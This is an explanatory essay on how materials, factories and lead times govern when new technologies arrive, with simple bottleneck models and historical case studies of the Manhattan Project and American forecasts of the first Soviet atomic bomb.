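# How Materials and Fabrication Set the Pace of New Technologies

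## How materials and factories set the date of a technology

Besides a working design, a new technology needs materials, a plant to process them, suppliers for the difficult parts and people trained to run the machines. The wait for any of these is called a lead time, the time between ordering a machine, or starting a mine or factory, and having it in use. In economics, *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Prescott and Kydland, 1982) uses lead times to help explain swings in US output. Its model relies partly on the assumption that new productive capital takes more than one period to construct.

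Because these needs are physical, people use them to forecast when a technology will arrive. For example, a factory that takes three years to build can't produce anything sooner. Governments have reasoned this way about rivals' atomic bombs, and analysts now do the same for AI chips, lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon), rare-earth magnets and humanoid robots. The general reasoning is sound, but it is easy to get the details wrong, starting with which date is being forecast.

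### Four dates

A technology has at least four possible arrival dates. The first is when somebody knows a design that should work, the second is when one unit works, the third is when a factory produces units in quantity, and the fourth is when enough units are in use to matter, whether by changing the course of a war or the price of a service. A forecast therefore needs a milestone, the exact event it predicts. Without one, the same forecast can look right judged by the second date and ten years wrong judged by the third.

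Military buyers routinely keep most of these dates apart. The US Department of Defense's *Manufacturing Readiness Level Definitions* set out ten levels. At level 3, a laboratory has experimental hardware, perhaps with limited functions. At level 6, a contractor can make a prototype system under conditions that resemble a shop floor, and should already have identified the parts with long lead times. Level 8 requires a pilot line that is ready for low-rate production, and level 10 is full-rate production. No level corresponds to the fourth date, because the number of units needed depends on the purpose and may range from one for a demonstration to more than a million for a consumer market.

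A technology can exist for years before it reaches the market. Pratt and Whitney had the first single-crystal turbine blades, which lack the internal boundaries that weaken hot metal, by the end of the 1960s. Such blades reached the commercial market only in 1982, according to the US National Academies' *Materials Development and Commercialization Process*. Even in an urgent programme, large-scale supply can lag behind the first deliveries. The American effort to develop COVID-19 vaccines aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. It met that first milestone, with the first shots given on December 14, 2020. But the US Government Accountability Office's audit *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that by January 31 companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million they had contracted to supply by the end of March.

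A forecaster who has chosen a milestone can start with a base rate, a forecast based on how long similar efforts took in the past, and then adjust for what is different about this one. For new materials, the National Academies drew on a 1971 analysis and concluded that a complete changeover takes at least a decade and more typically as much as 25 years. The times vary widely. Detergent went from 10 to 90 percent of the American soap market in under nine years, while electric-arc furnaces took 47 years to displace the older open-hearth furnaces in specialty steel. These figures help in estimating the fourth date but are almost no help with the second. They also leave out materials that never succeeded in replacing older ones.

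### Time to the first unit

A simple model covers the second date when one scarce material is the main obstacle:

time to the first unit = time to build the plant + (material needed ÷ monthly output)

Suppose a hypothetical device needs 60 kg of a purified material. The plant that makes the material takes 24 months to build and then produces 5 kg a month, so collecting 60 kg takes another 12 months. The first device is ready at month 36, and another follows every year. This assumes that the designers finish while the plant is being built and that assembly takes no time. The table varies one factor at a time.

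| Change to the plan | First device | Second device | Devices by month 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 36 | Month 48 | 3 |
| Plant twice as large | Month 30 | Month 36 | 6 |
| Construction six months shorter | Month 30 | Month 42 | 3 |
| Design that needs only 30 kg | Month 30 | Month 36 | 6 |
| Half yield in the plant's first year | Month 42 | Month 54 | 2 |
| 60 kg stockpile and no plant | At once | Never | 1 |

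Doubling the plant halves the collecting time but doesn't change the building time, so the first device arrives only six months sooner. No plant of any size could make it arrive before month 24. If the larger plant took six months longer to build, the first device would arrive no sooner, but the later rate would still double from one device a year to two.

A rival that already holds 60 kg skips the wait for its first device. It needs a plant to make a second, and if it starts building the standard plant at month zero, the second device comes at month 36.

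### Yearly output and its bottleneck

For the third date the first model is too narrow, because a product made in quantity usually needs many scarce things at once. Here the useful quantity is the component ceiling: the most units a year that the existing supply of one part or material could support. Dividing the yearly supply by the amount each unit needs gives the ceiling, and then:

yearly output = the smallest of the component ceilings

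Suppose a machine needs two special bearings, half a kilogram of a rare metal and one control unit. Each year, suppliers can deliver 20,000 bearings, 6,000 kg of the metal and 15,000 control units. That is enough bearings for 10,000 machines, enough metal for 12,000 and enough control units for 15,000, so output is limited to 10,000 machines a year. Bearings are the bottleneck, the input whose supply currently limits total output, and extra metal or control units would go unused.

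If the supply of bearings doubles, there are enough for 20,000 machines, but output rises only to 12,000 because the metal runs out. If the supply of metal doubles too, output rises only to 15,000, because the control units run out. Relieving one shortage raises output only until another input runs short, so a forecaster who expects output to double when the supply of one part doubles will predict too much.

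The supply of a component limits how much can be built, but real output can fall well below that limit because other industries may buy the same part. Manufacturers may also have the material but lack the means to work it. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (2026) calculates material needs from the contents of each piece of equipment, and cautions that plant throughput, skilled labour, qualification rules and lead times could reduce deliveries further. Leaving such limits out of a model can reverse its conclusion. *Generation Expansion Planning with Upstream Supply Chain Constraints* (2025) modelled Maryland's electricity supply and found that clean power could fully replace retiring plants if materials were unlimited and lead times were zero. With supply limits and sustained growth in demand, the same model produced widespread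 power cuts.

The opposite mistake is to treat today's lowest production ceiling as permanent. A shortage raises prices, which brings in new suppliers and encourages designers to use less of the scarce input. CleanTechnica's *CleanTech Constraints Are Real, But They Aren’t Static* makes this case for minerals and power grids, while granting that industrial capacity can lag demand for years. A component ceiling is therefore a decent guide to next year's output but a poor guide to output ten years out, unless the forecaster also estimates how fast the ceiling can move.

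### What shortens a lead time

Spending more money is the obvious way to speed up development. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, describes three ways to do this: putting more people on the job, with diminishing returns; starting a later step before an earlier one has yielded all its results; and pursuing several approaches at once. The vaccine programme used the second method. Companies began large-scale manufacturing while clinical trials were still running, at the risk of wasting the doses if the trials failed.

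Studies differ on how much time extra spending can save. For software projects, an article in Communications of the ACM (2019) surveys several studies and cost models and reports that they agree extra spending shortens a schedule by at most 25 percent. *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) examines 459 oil and gas projects and finds that about 88 percent could have gone faster at lower cost, with an average saving of $6.3 million for each month gained. The two findings are compatible if most projects carry a good deal of slack. Removing slack saves both time and money, and each further month gained becomes expensive only after the slack is gone. If so, ordinary commercial building times are a poor guide for forecasting what a determined government or company could do.

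Parallel attempts help when nobody knows which approach will work. Scherer retells an example by the economist Richard Nelson, in which an air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype takes 20 months to build. It has a 0.4 probability of being a good design, which needs 20 more months, and a 0.6 probability of being a poor one, which needs 50 more. With one prototype, the expected time is 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 months. With two, the chance that both are poor drops to 0.36, and the expected time falls to 50.8 months. The expected cost also falls, from $90 million to $88 million, because the second prototype is cheap and a poor design is expensive to finish. A third prototype would reduce the expected time to about 46.5 months, at a slightly higher cost. No number of prototypes could reduce it below 40 months, the time a good design takes. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel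 R and D Efforts*, recommended the strategy for cases where the advance sought is large, the best approach is uncertain and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. When everyone knows how to build a plant, building a second one adds output but doesn't change when the first is finished.

Converting an existing plant removes most of the building time from the first model, but only if a suitable plant exists. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026) calls the mobilisations of the Second World War, the Korean War and the COVID-19 pandemic exceptional because existing factories suited the needed products reasonably well in each case.

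Substitution means replacing a scarce material, part or process with another, usually with some loss of performance. It can ease a limit set by a scarce component or remove the need to build a plant. It can also shift the bottleneck to the replacement's own supply chain. Stockpiles relieve a shortage immediately, but only until they run out.

The last item on the list is the knowledge that a technology works, which costs nothing to keep. Followers who have it often also know which approaches to ignore. In 1990 American engineers took apart a new Lexus and found that the maker had laser-welded steel sheets of different thicknesses together before stamping them into body parts. Within three years an American industry was supplying such sheets. The National Academies estimate that picking up a proven idea saved at least a decade, though it helped that laser welding was already mature and that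 a German pioneer of the method joined in.

### What money shortens least

Construction is the first source of delay because many of its steps must happen in order. Concrete must set before machines go in, and machines must go in before anyone can test them. Investors' caution adds further delay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors in AI will prefer to expand in steps of perhaps tenfold, checking the returns after each. A thousandfold expansion would then take three steps, or six years if each step took two, even if ample money were available at the start.

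Qualification, the proof that a process reliably makes a product fit for use, is slow because failure can have serious consequences. The National Academies report that it takes longer as complexity and liability increase, from sporting goods to electronics, cars and then aircraft, and that certifying a new material can take nearly as long as a patent lasts. Qualification caused part of the delay to single-crystal blades. After some blades of a related, earlier type failed a military test, Pratt and Whitney spent five years on the remaining metallurgical problems.

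The third slow step is learning to raise yield, the share of output good enough to use. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) explains why yields start low when a process leaves the laboratory. Highly trained people develop the recipe in small batches on very precise equipment, while the factory runs large batches with an ordinary workforce and machines that often cannot hold the same tolerances. In chemistry, going from 10 grams to 10 kilograms takes more than multiplying every quantity by a thousand. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* therefore distinguishes time-to-market from time-to-volume, with a period of low yields and low production rates in between.

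Progress in that period has diminishing returns. Terwiesch and Xu cite a model in which each halving of waste takes roughly the same effort. Suppose a new plant wastes 80 percent of what it makes. The first halving raises the yield from 20 to 60 percent and triples the useful output, while the third raises it from 80 to 90 percent and adds only an eighth. Changing the recipe lowers the yield in the short run, because some of what the staff have learned no longer applies. In the model, knowledge rises with the effort put into learning and falls with every change to the process. Intel froze its process during the transfer to a new factory, and even bought the same machines its development plant had used, though they were outdated by then. A substitution forced by a shortage also changes the process, so it can lower the yield even as it relieves a bottleneck.

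Gaining experience faster doesn't seem to help much either. *The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) found that British fertility clinics that built up experience faster had lower success rates. Clinics are very different from factories, but the result is consistent with the general pattern.

The vaccine programme faced several of these obstacles at once. The US government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, but GAO still found too few suitable plants and too few people trained to run them. One manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that normally shipped within a week.

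### Surprise about the date and surprise about the scale

Heavy physical needs matter to a forecast about a rival because they slow the rival down and leave traces that outsiders can observe, such as a plant, a shipment or a power line. A plant that takes 24 months to build gives observers two years to notice it. The Defense Science Board (2009), an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, observed that these traces are fainter where space, cyber and nuclear programmes can adapt civilian materials. Clark also warns in *Scientific and Technical Intelligence Analysis*, a CIA article from the 1970s, that a lack of intelligence about a foreign weapon cannot show that the weapon does not exist.

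But a forecaster who reasons from these needs may wrongly assume that a rival must follow the route the forecaster knows. Clark recalls that American missile experts delayed a correct assessment of a Soviet missile for years by insisting on applying American design approaches to it. The Defense Science Board also found that the United States often assumed its adversaries brought weapons into service as slowly as it did. The Department of Defense's *Terms of Reference* (2008) for the Board's study lists manufacturing capability among the factors that set the pace, and adds that an adversary who cares less about process and cost may move faster than expected.

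In the invented example, such a forecaster knows that one design needs 60 kg and that the plant takes 24 months to build, and so predicts the rival's first device in month 36. If the rival has a design that needs only 30 kg, it finishes the device in month 30. The forecaster is right about the physical constraints but mistakes one design's requirement for a requirement of the technology.

The National Academies use the term "temporal surprise" for cases where a group progresses faster than others anticipated. A forecaster can be wrong about the date in this way and still be right about the scale, or the reverse. The earlier forecast put the first device at month 36 and output at one device a year. A rival with a 60 kg stockpile and no plant beats that date by three years, but by month 60 it has one device where the forecaster expected three. A rival with a plant twice the expected size beats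 the date by only six months, but has six devices by month 60. To avoid being surprised by the date, a forecaster has to look for stockpiles, lighter designs and plants that the rival could convert. Forecasting the scale requires estimates of the plant's capacity and of every component ceiling, and very little about either can be inferred from the date of the first unit.

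## The American atomic bomb, 1942 to 1945

The Manhattan Project was the US Army's programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. On September 17, 1942, the Army put it under Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon. The first test took place in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. Three weeks later the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, and then a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. Scientists had the outline of the physics by 1941, and most of the money and labour after that went into producing the material inside the bombs.

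### Two materials, each with its own industry

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms, as they split, split others fast enough to cause an explosion. Natural uranium is unsuitable because only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, the kind that works, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot keep the reaction going. The two are chemically identical, so a very large plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in weight, repeating the process many times. A nuclear reactor makes the other usable material, plutonium, from some of the uranium-238 in its fuel. A chemical plant then has to extract the plutonium from fuel so radioactive that the staff must operate the equipment by remote control. In 1942 nobody had built either industry. The US Department of Energy (2010), in its official history of the project, says that going from the laboratory to a full plutonium extraction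 plant meant increasing the scale roughly a billionfold.

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to making uranium-235 and plutonium. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives total spending to the end of 1945 as $1.89 billion in the dollars of the time. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which made the uranium-235, took $1.19 billion, or 63 percent. Hanford in Washington State, which made the plutonium, took $390 million, or 21 percent. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, took $74 million, or about 4 percent. Other research took $70 million and a laboratory at Oak Ridge took $27 million, bringing the total for research and design to 9 percent.

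Los Alamos also had only a small share of the workforce. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found that the project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944, with a couple of thousand at most in Los Alamos and its related operations. An average of 20 percent of construction workers at Hanford and 17 percent at Oak Ridge left each month, so the project hired far more people than it employed at any one time. Wellerstein estimates that it had hired about 485,000 people by August 1945, though some of them may have signed on twice.

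### From appointment to test

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 17, 1942 | Groves takes charge |
| December 2, 1942 | First chain reaction, in an experimental reactor in Chicago |
| December 28, 1942 | President Roosevelt approves full-scale plants |
| February 1943 | Construction of the first uranium plant begins at Oak Ridge |
| November 1943 | That plant's first units are ready; a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge starts making plutonium |
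| February 1944 | Oak Ridge has its first 200 grams or so of partly enriched uranium |
| September 27, 1944 | First Hanford reactor starts up |
| February 2, 1945 | Los Alamos receives its first plutonium from Hanford |
| About March 1945 | Oak Ridge sends enough uranium-235 for Los Alamos's experiments |
| May 1945 | Plutonium begins to arrive in quantity |
| July 16, 1945 | First test |

For uranium, producing enough material took longer than building the plant. The first Oak Ridge plant started up nine months after groundbreaking, but producing enough uranium for one bomb took about 20 more months, including long stretches of repair and enlargement. For plutonium, construction took longer than production. Almost 21 months passed between the choice of the Hanford site and the first reactor's start-up, and the Trinity test followed less than ten months later.

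The uranium bomb is better evidence than the plutonium bomb that production set the date. Los Alamos froze the uranium bomb's design in February 1945 and trusted it enough to skip a test, so from then on the laboratory was mainly waiting for uranium. The design of the plutonium bomb nearly set the date itself. The laboratory had to abandon its first plutonium design in July 1944 and approved the replacement only in March 1945, two months before plutonium began to arrive in quantity. A few more months of trouble with the design would have delayed the test, but finishing it a year earlier would have gained little because there was no plutonium to put in it.

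### What the planners forecast

The people running the project kept forecasting its end date, and the Department of Energy's history records what they said.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| May 1941 | US National Academy of Sciences committee | No bomb before 1945 |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee, a British scientific panel | A bomb in about two years |
| March 1942 | Vannevar Bush, head of US wartime research | Possible in 1944 |
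| November 1942 | DuPont, the chemical company that later built Hanford | Plutonium in quantity by 1945 at best, and probably not |
| December 1942 | Bush | Possible in the first half of 1945, unlikely sooner |
| August 1944 | Groves | One uranium bomb by August 1, 1945, and one or two more that year |

The British panel's forecast was off by two years. The panel had relied on a single method of separating uranium, gaseous diffusion, and the American plant that used it was still going through leak tests in the winter of 1944–45. The Academy committee got the year right, but partly by luck, since it did not yet understand what kind of reaction a bomb would need. Forecasts became accurate from late 1942, after engineers had looked at the plants. Bush's date was about two weeks before the test, and Groves's was five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Groves's conditional forecast of a second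 type of bomb by the end of June 1945, made at the same time, was less accurate.

An outsider shouldn't expect to predict completion dates as well as Groves did, because he could spend more money to meet a date and knew which plants were in trouble.

### A factor of ten

Groves had to order the plants before anyone knew how much material they needed to produce. *Groves on Making the Bomb*, an extract from his memoirs, describes a meeting in Chicago on October 5, 1942 with Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the plutonium research, and about fifteen senior colleagues. They gave Groves an estimate of the material that one bomb would need. He asked how accurate it was, expecting to hear 25 or 50 percent, and was "horrified" when they answered that it was correct within a factor of ten, so an estimate of 100 pounds could mean anything from 10 pounds to 1,000.

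Some invented numbers show how this affected planning. Suppose a plant makes 10 pounds a month, and the best guess is that a bomb needs 100 pounds. At that rate, the first bomb takes ten months. If it needs only 10 pounds, it takes one month, and if it needs 1,000, it takes more than eight years. A plant sized for the worst case would be ten times as large as the best guess calls for, and might turn out to be a hundred times the size needed.

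Groves saw no option but to go ahead and hope the error would shrink. On the same visit he told the Chicago scientists to settle on a reactor design within a week, on the principle that even a wrong decision was better than none. In July 1943 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as previously estimated. Groves responded by doubling the size of the first uranium plant. By his account, the uncertainty lasted until shortly before the test.

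### How the project bought time

The project used all three of Scherer's ways of trading money for time: more people, overlapping steps and parallel approaches. In May 1942 its scientific leaders could not choose among four ways to make the material, so they recommended pursuing all four. By November they had dropped the centrifuge because its parts kept failing in trials. The plutonium reactors and two methods of separating uranium went ahead at full scale.

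Groves never got to the point of picking the best uranium method and dropping the others, as the buyer does in Nelson's argument for parallel work. In early 1944 the first plant, which separated uranium with giant magnets, was producing far less than planned, and the gaseous diffusion plant still lacked a workable version of its key component. That spring Oppenheimer pointed out a small Navy project using another method, which reviewers had set aside in 1940 and again in 1942. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to get a plant using this method running at Oak Ridge, with steam from a nearly complete power station. The plant cost $16 million, less than 1 percent of the project's total. By early 1945 the three uranium plants were running in combination, with the partly enriched output of some serving as feed for another. Nobody had planned in 1942 to combine the methods, which had begun as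 rivals.

Overlapping the steps was riskier. Groves told DuPont to begin designing and building the plutonium plants on December 1, 1942, one day before the Chicago experiment proved that a chain reaction was possible. Construction at Hanford's first reactor site began in August 1943, over two months before the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge started up. The uranium plants had no pilot stage, which led to problems at the magnet plant. In late 1943 its tanks leaked, its welds failed and its magnet coils shorted out, so Groves shut the first unit down and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Even with this delay, skipping the pilot stage probably saved time.

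Hanford's first reactor lost power within hours of starting because of an effect nobody had foreseen. Over the objections of scientists who thought the company too cautious, DuPont had built in enough spare capacity to overcome the problem. Groves's biographer Robert Norris, in an interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (2013), argues that without that capacity the plutonium would not have been ready when it was.

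### Ore and silver

The bomb project did not have to wait for uranium ore, because a supply was already in New York. Edgar Sengier ran Union Minière, the Belgian company that owned the Shinkolobwe uranium mine in the Congo. British scientists had warned him what might happen if Germany got the ore, according to the National Park Service's *Staten Island Warehouse*, and in 1940 he shipped about 1,200 tons of it, half the mine's stock, to New York. He tried for two years to interest the US government in buying it, without success. On September 18, 1942, the day after Groves's appointment, Groves's future deputy Kenneth Nichols met Sengier and made a deal for the ore. In a version retold by Y-12 (2012), the government complex that grew out of the magnet plant, Nichols could hardly believe his luck. The Department of Energy, however, counts the same ore among the supplies on hand in the first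 half of 1942, before the deal.

Either way, the purchase spared the project a long wait for ore, because the mine had flooded and the ore from Canada and the western United States was much poorer. The Nuclear Museum puts the Congolese ore at 65 percent uranium and says that contracts arranged that September covered 4,200 tons in all. Union Minière eventually supplied about two-thirds of the project's uranium, from a source that Groves later tried to monopolise. But the ore still had to be purified, and by Groves's account there was not enough purified uranium for even the Chicago experiment until late 1942.

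The copper shortage was different, because the metal existed but the rest of the war effort needed it too. The magnets required so much that the Army borrowed silver from the US Treasury to wind the coils instead. Y-12's *Our Hidden Past* gives the amount as 14,700 tons. Physicist Cameron Reed's *Bullion to B-fields* dates the withdrawals from October 1942 to September 1944. The last bars went back to the Treasury in 1970, and Inside Science's *Silver Crucial For WWII Bomb* (2010) reports that only about 0.04 percent of the silver was missing.

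The silver had been sitting in a vault, and it conducts electricity slightly better than copper, so the magnets worked at least as well with it. Even with the loan, electronic tubes, generators and regulators remained scarce, and the Department of Energy's history calls these shortages the most serious threat to the plant's deadline. They persisted even though Groves had the highest priority rating for supplies, which Norris says Groves got in his first days by threatening to complain to the president. Labour was also short. In the summer of 1943 DuPont stopped work on Hanford's chemical plants, partly because it lacked workers, and concentrated on the first reactor.

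### Germany's early start

German chemists discovered fission in 1938, and in April 1939 the chemist Paul Harteck alerted the German War Office to the new physics. The American government first funded fission research ten months later, with $6,000. But Germany never built the industry needed to make a bomb. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor research, describes German experiments that used a few tons of uranium oxide and, in one early case, about 150 kg of heavy water.

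A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite and heavy water both work, but heavy water was scarce. The Germans chose heavy water, which was available only at great expense from one Norwegian hydroelectric plant, as a project veteran recalls in *Work on the Manhattan Project, Subsequent Events, and Little Known Facts* (2009). American scientists also thought heavy water superior but had very little of it, so Compton went ahead with graphite. The project still spent $27 million on heavy-water plants, partly as insurance.

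Accounts differ on why the Germans rejected graphite. In a 1967 interview, Werner Heisenberg, their leading physicist, blamed an incorrect measurement by Walther Bothe. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) compares American and German graphite and concludes that Bothe was right, because the German material really was impractical. In an article quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist who worked on the Allied bomb, also wrote that Bothe had measured correctly. According to Peierls, the supposedly pure graphite contained impurities too slight for chemists to detect. If so, the Germans' mistake was to treat a flaw in their own graphite as a property of all graphite. The veteran's complaint that the German physicists did not consult chemists and engineers fits this explanation.

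A second dispute concerns why the whole programme stayed small. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939 - 1945* (2016), which is favourable to Heisenberg, says that by 1941 he had judged a bomb possible in principle but many years away, beyond Germany's means in wartime and probably beyond its enemies' too. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, then supported only a small reactor project. Peierls objected that the Germans never carefully estimated how much material a bomb needs, and so tended to overestimate its size.

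The two accounts are compatible. Heisenberg's forecast was reasonable for Germany, since even the American project, with 125,000 workers, did not test a bomb until ten weeks after Germany surrendered. The forecast was wrong about the United States, and when Heisenberg, then a prisoner in England, heard about Hiroshima, he at first refused to believe that the bomb was nuclear. In October 1942 Groves had been nearly as ignorant of how much fissile material a bomb needed, but he built the plants anyway.

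### What the Allies believed about Germany

The Americans made the opposite error. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of US atomic intelligence, describes a widespread belief that the German project was well ahead of the American one. Groves's intelligence team did not find strong evidence until 1944 that Germany would not have a bomb in time to affect the war. According to the notes to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the German effort had foundered by mid-1942 without leaving the laboratory. The Americans therefore kept trying to beat the German project for about two years after it had failed.

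The fear rested largely on the quality of German science. Houghton explains that scientific intelligence, then a new field, judged a country by its researchers and laboratories to infer what it might build. That was reasonable in 1941, when little else was known. By 1943 the Americans had Oak Ridge as an example of what a bomb programme required, and could ask whether Germany had a similar plant. Failing to find one would have been weak evidence at first, because they had little reliable intelligence.

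US intelligence made no major effort to investigate a Japanese bomb, Houghton reports, because it believed that Japan lacked the raw materials, industrial capacity and enough qualified physicists, and because it had seen no sign of Japanese interest. Japan did not build a bomb, but when Groves used similar reasoning about the Soviet Union after the war, his prediction was much less accurate.

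## American forecasts of the Soviet atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. An American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive traces on September 3 (Burr, 2009). On September 20, three days before President Truman announced the explosion, CIA analysts repeated their forecast that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953.

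The American forecasters had an easier task than most. They were watching one country and one technology, and they worked for the government that had just built the bomb. They also thought a shortage of good uranium ore would hold the Soviets back.

### The forecasts

Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) collect most of the forecasts from those years.

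| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Milestone | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves | 3 years for the science and 5 for the industry with a major effort; 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace | Industrial problems solved | Weak Soviet industry and engineering |
| October 1945 | Groves | 5 to 20 years | "To do this work" | How hard the country tried |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | 6 years (1951) | A bomb | Competent Soviet physicists |
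| November 1945 | Groves | 15 to 20 years, more likely 20 | Unspecified | Work in complete secrecy |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years (1951) | Making atomic weapons | Motive, talent, technology, starting point and uranium |
| October 1946 | Central Intelligence Group, soon to become the CIA | 1950 to 1953 | A bomb at "the stage of production" | Soviet industry, Soviet and German science, US experience |
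| June 1947 | The same analysts | January 1950 at the earliest | One bomb | US timetable and ore |
| December 1947 | CIA | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 | Producing a bomb | Ore and Allied experience |
| May 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | 1952 at the earliest, and perhaps not before 1970 | Obtaining a bomb | Unspecified |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probably | First bomb completed | Ore and Allied experience |
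| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | By January 1951 | A bomb | Shortage of uranium |
| August 24, 1949 | CIA | Same as July 1948 | First bomb | Same, with low-grade ore of unknown extent |

All of these dates were too late. Szilard, Bethe and Seitz missed by about two years, and the British committee by 16 months. Groves gave three ranges in three months, with upper ends between 1955 and 1965. A few people guessed earlier dates. Senator Arthur Vandenberg wrote in December 1945 that the Soviets might need only two years, which proved too short, but within six months he was thinking of five. Truman thought the Soviets would never build a bomb, according to Houghton (2014) in *(W)Archives*.

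Steury describes the CIA's forecasts as becoming more precise and less accurate as the Soviet test approached, because the analysts began with a range of 1950 to 1953 and then put more and more weight on the end of it. In July 1948, 14 months before the test, they put the most probable date five years away.

In October 1949 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the agency had been off by only "a few months". That was true of the earliest date in its estimates, mid-1950, which Hillenkoetter had called only "remotely possible" in July 1948. Burr recounts that the committee's chairman then read out the most probable date from those estimates.

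### From scarce ore to a late bomb

After the war the United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's uranium through a joint body, the Combined Development Trust, chaired by Groves. In a secret letter that December, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves (1945) put the Trust countries' share at 97 percent of the output of countries then producing uranium. Gordin gives 97 percent as their share of all known uranium, a much stronger claim. Groves credited the Trust with only 35 percent of the large, low-grade deposits that might be developed in ten years or more, regardless of cost, and divided the rest between Russia and Argentina. He thought Russian ore would probably stay out of reach "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

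The quality of the ore made this argument persuasive. According to Steury, the Trust's best ore was at least 50 percent uranium, while the Soviets often had to work ore with 1 or 2 percent. At those grades, miners have to dig and process 25 to 50 times as much ore to get the same amount of uranium. Analysts relied on prewar geological surveys to estimate how much ore the Soviets had. These surveys were less reliable than they seemed because, as Gordin points out, few people had looked for uranium before the war, when it had few uses.

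Export restrictions strengthened the analysts' confidence. In April 1946 the US government restricted sales of equipment that might help in making uranium. Lowenhaupt, a scientist who worked on the estimates, recalls in the memoir *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that the restrictions blocked an order for vacuum pumps placed by Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York. By March 1948 CIA analysts believed that Soviet atomic plants were short of equipment and running near capacity. Steury thinks this belief probably explains why their forecast moved towards 1953. Lowenhaupt is unsure whether the restrictions slowed the programme at all, though they did push Soviet-bloc factories into making a wider range of equipment. Some goods also got through. Lowenhaupt's earlier article *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes about $3 million of Soviet purchases in America, apparently for the atomic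 programme, including the machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium ore wastes.

In their report of June 1, 1947, the analysts based their forecast on the Soviet supply of uranium ore and metal. They estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. They judged that the programme was going badly and had made only enough metal for a very small experimental reactor, like the one that ran in Chicago in December 1942. In the worst case, they reasoned, the Soviets would progress from there as fast as the Americans, who had taken a little over 31 months to get from the Chicago reactor to their first bomb test. Counting 31 months from June 1947 gives January 1950, which the report called the "absolute lower limit".

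Reserves, however, are a poor guide to the date of a first bomb. Groves's letter put the smallest practicable working stock for an atomic project at 100 tons of uranium and thorium. By the analysts' own count, the Soviets already had four times that minimum, since the 514 tons of oxide contained about 436 tons of uranium. The Manhattan Project had acquired about 9,100 tons of oxide by January 1947, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*, but its original goal in 1942 was only about 1,500 tons. Poor reserves could limit how many bombs a country built, and low-grade ore could slow the collection of the first few hundred tons. Once a country had collected those tons, the size of its remaining reserves no longer affected the first bomb.

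In the CIA's next revision, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), Hillenkoetter told Truman that earlier figures for Soviet uranium had been too low. He raised the forecast of bomb production to at most 20 bombs by 1955 if the first came in 1953, or at most 50 if it came in 1950. The most probable date for the first bomb stayed at mid-1953 despite the larger estimate of ore, so it is hard to see how a shortage of ore could have justified that date.

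### What the Soviets used

Accounts differ on where the Soviet ore came from. Steury stresses deposits in the Ural Mountains, which the Soviets were working by 1946 and for which Western analysts had no direct evidence. Wikipedia's *Soviet atomic bomb project* emphasises the Taboshar mine in Tajikistan and the mines of Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany. American officials at the time thought most of the ore came from outside the Soviet Union. In a note attached to the interagency estimate of July 1949, the State Department put yearly Soviet output at 570 to 850 tons of oxide, including 470 to 700 tons from abroad, nearly all of it from Saxony and Czechoslovakia. That share may be too high, since the Americans knew least about mines inside the Soviet Union. Still, Germany and Czechoslovakia were clearly major sources, and the Soviets controlled the Saxon mines because their army had occupied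 the region.

The Saxon mines also show how fast a determined government could raise output from poor deposits. A Soviet-led search for ore began there in September 1945, five weeks after Hiroshima, and mining started the following April. Wismut, the company that grew out of the operation, reports producing 17.2 tons of uranium in 1946. The State Department estimated that in mid-1949 the mines were producing 250 to 400 tons of oxide a year, more than ten times the 1946 figure. It also expected the Soviets to exhaust the Saxon deposits in about another year.

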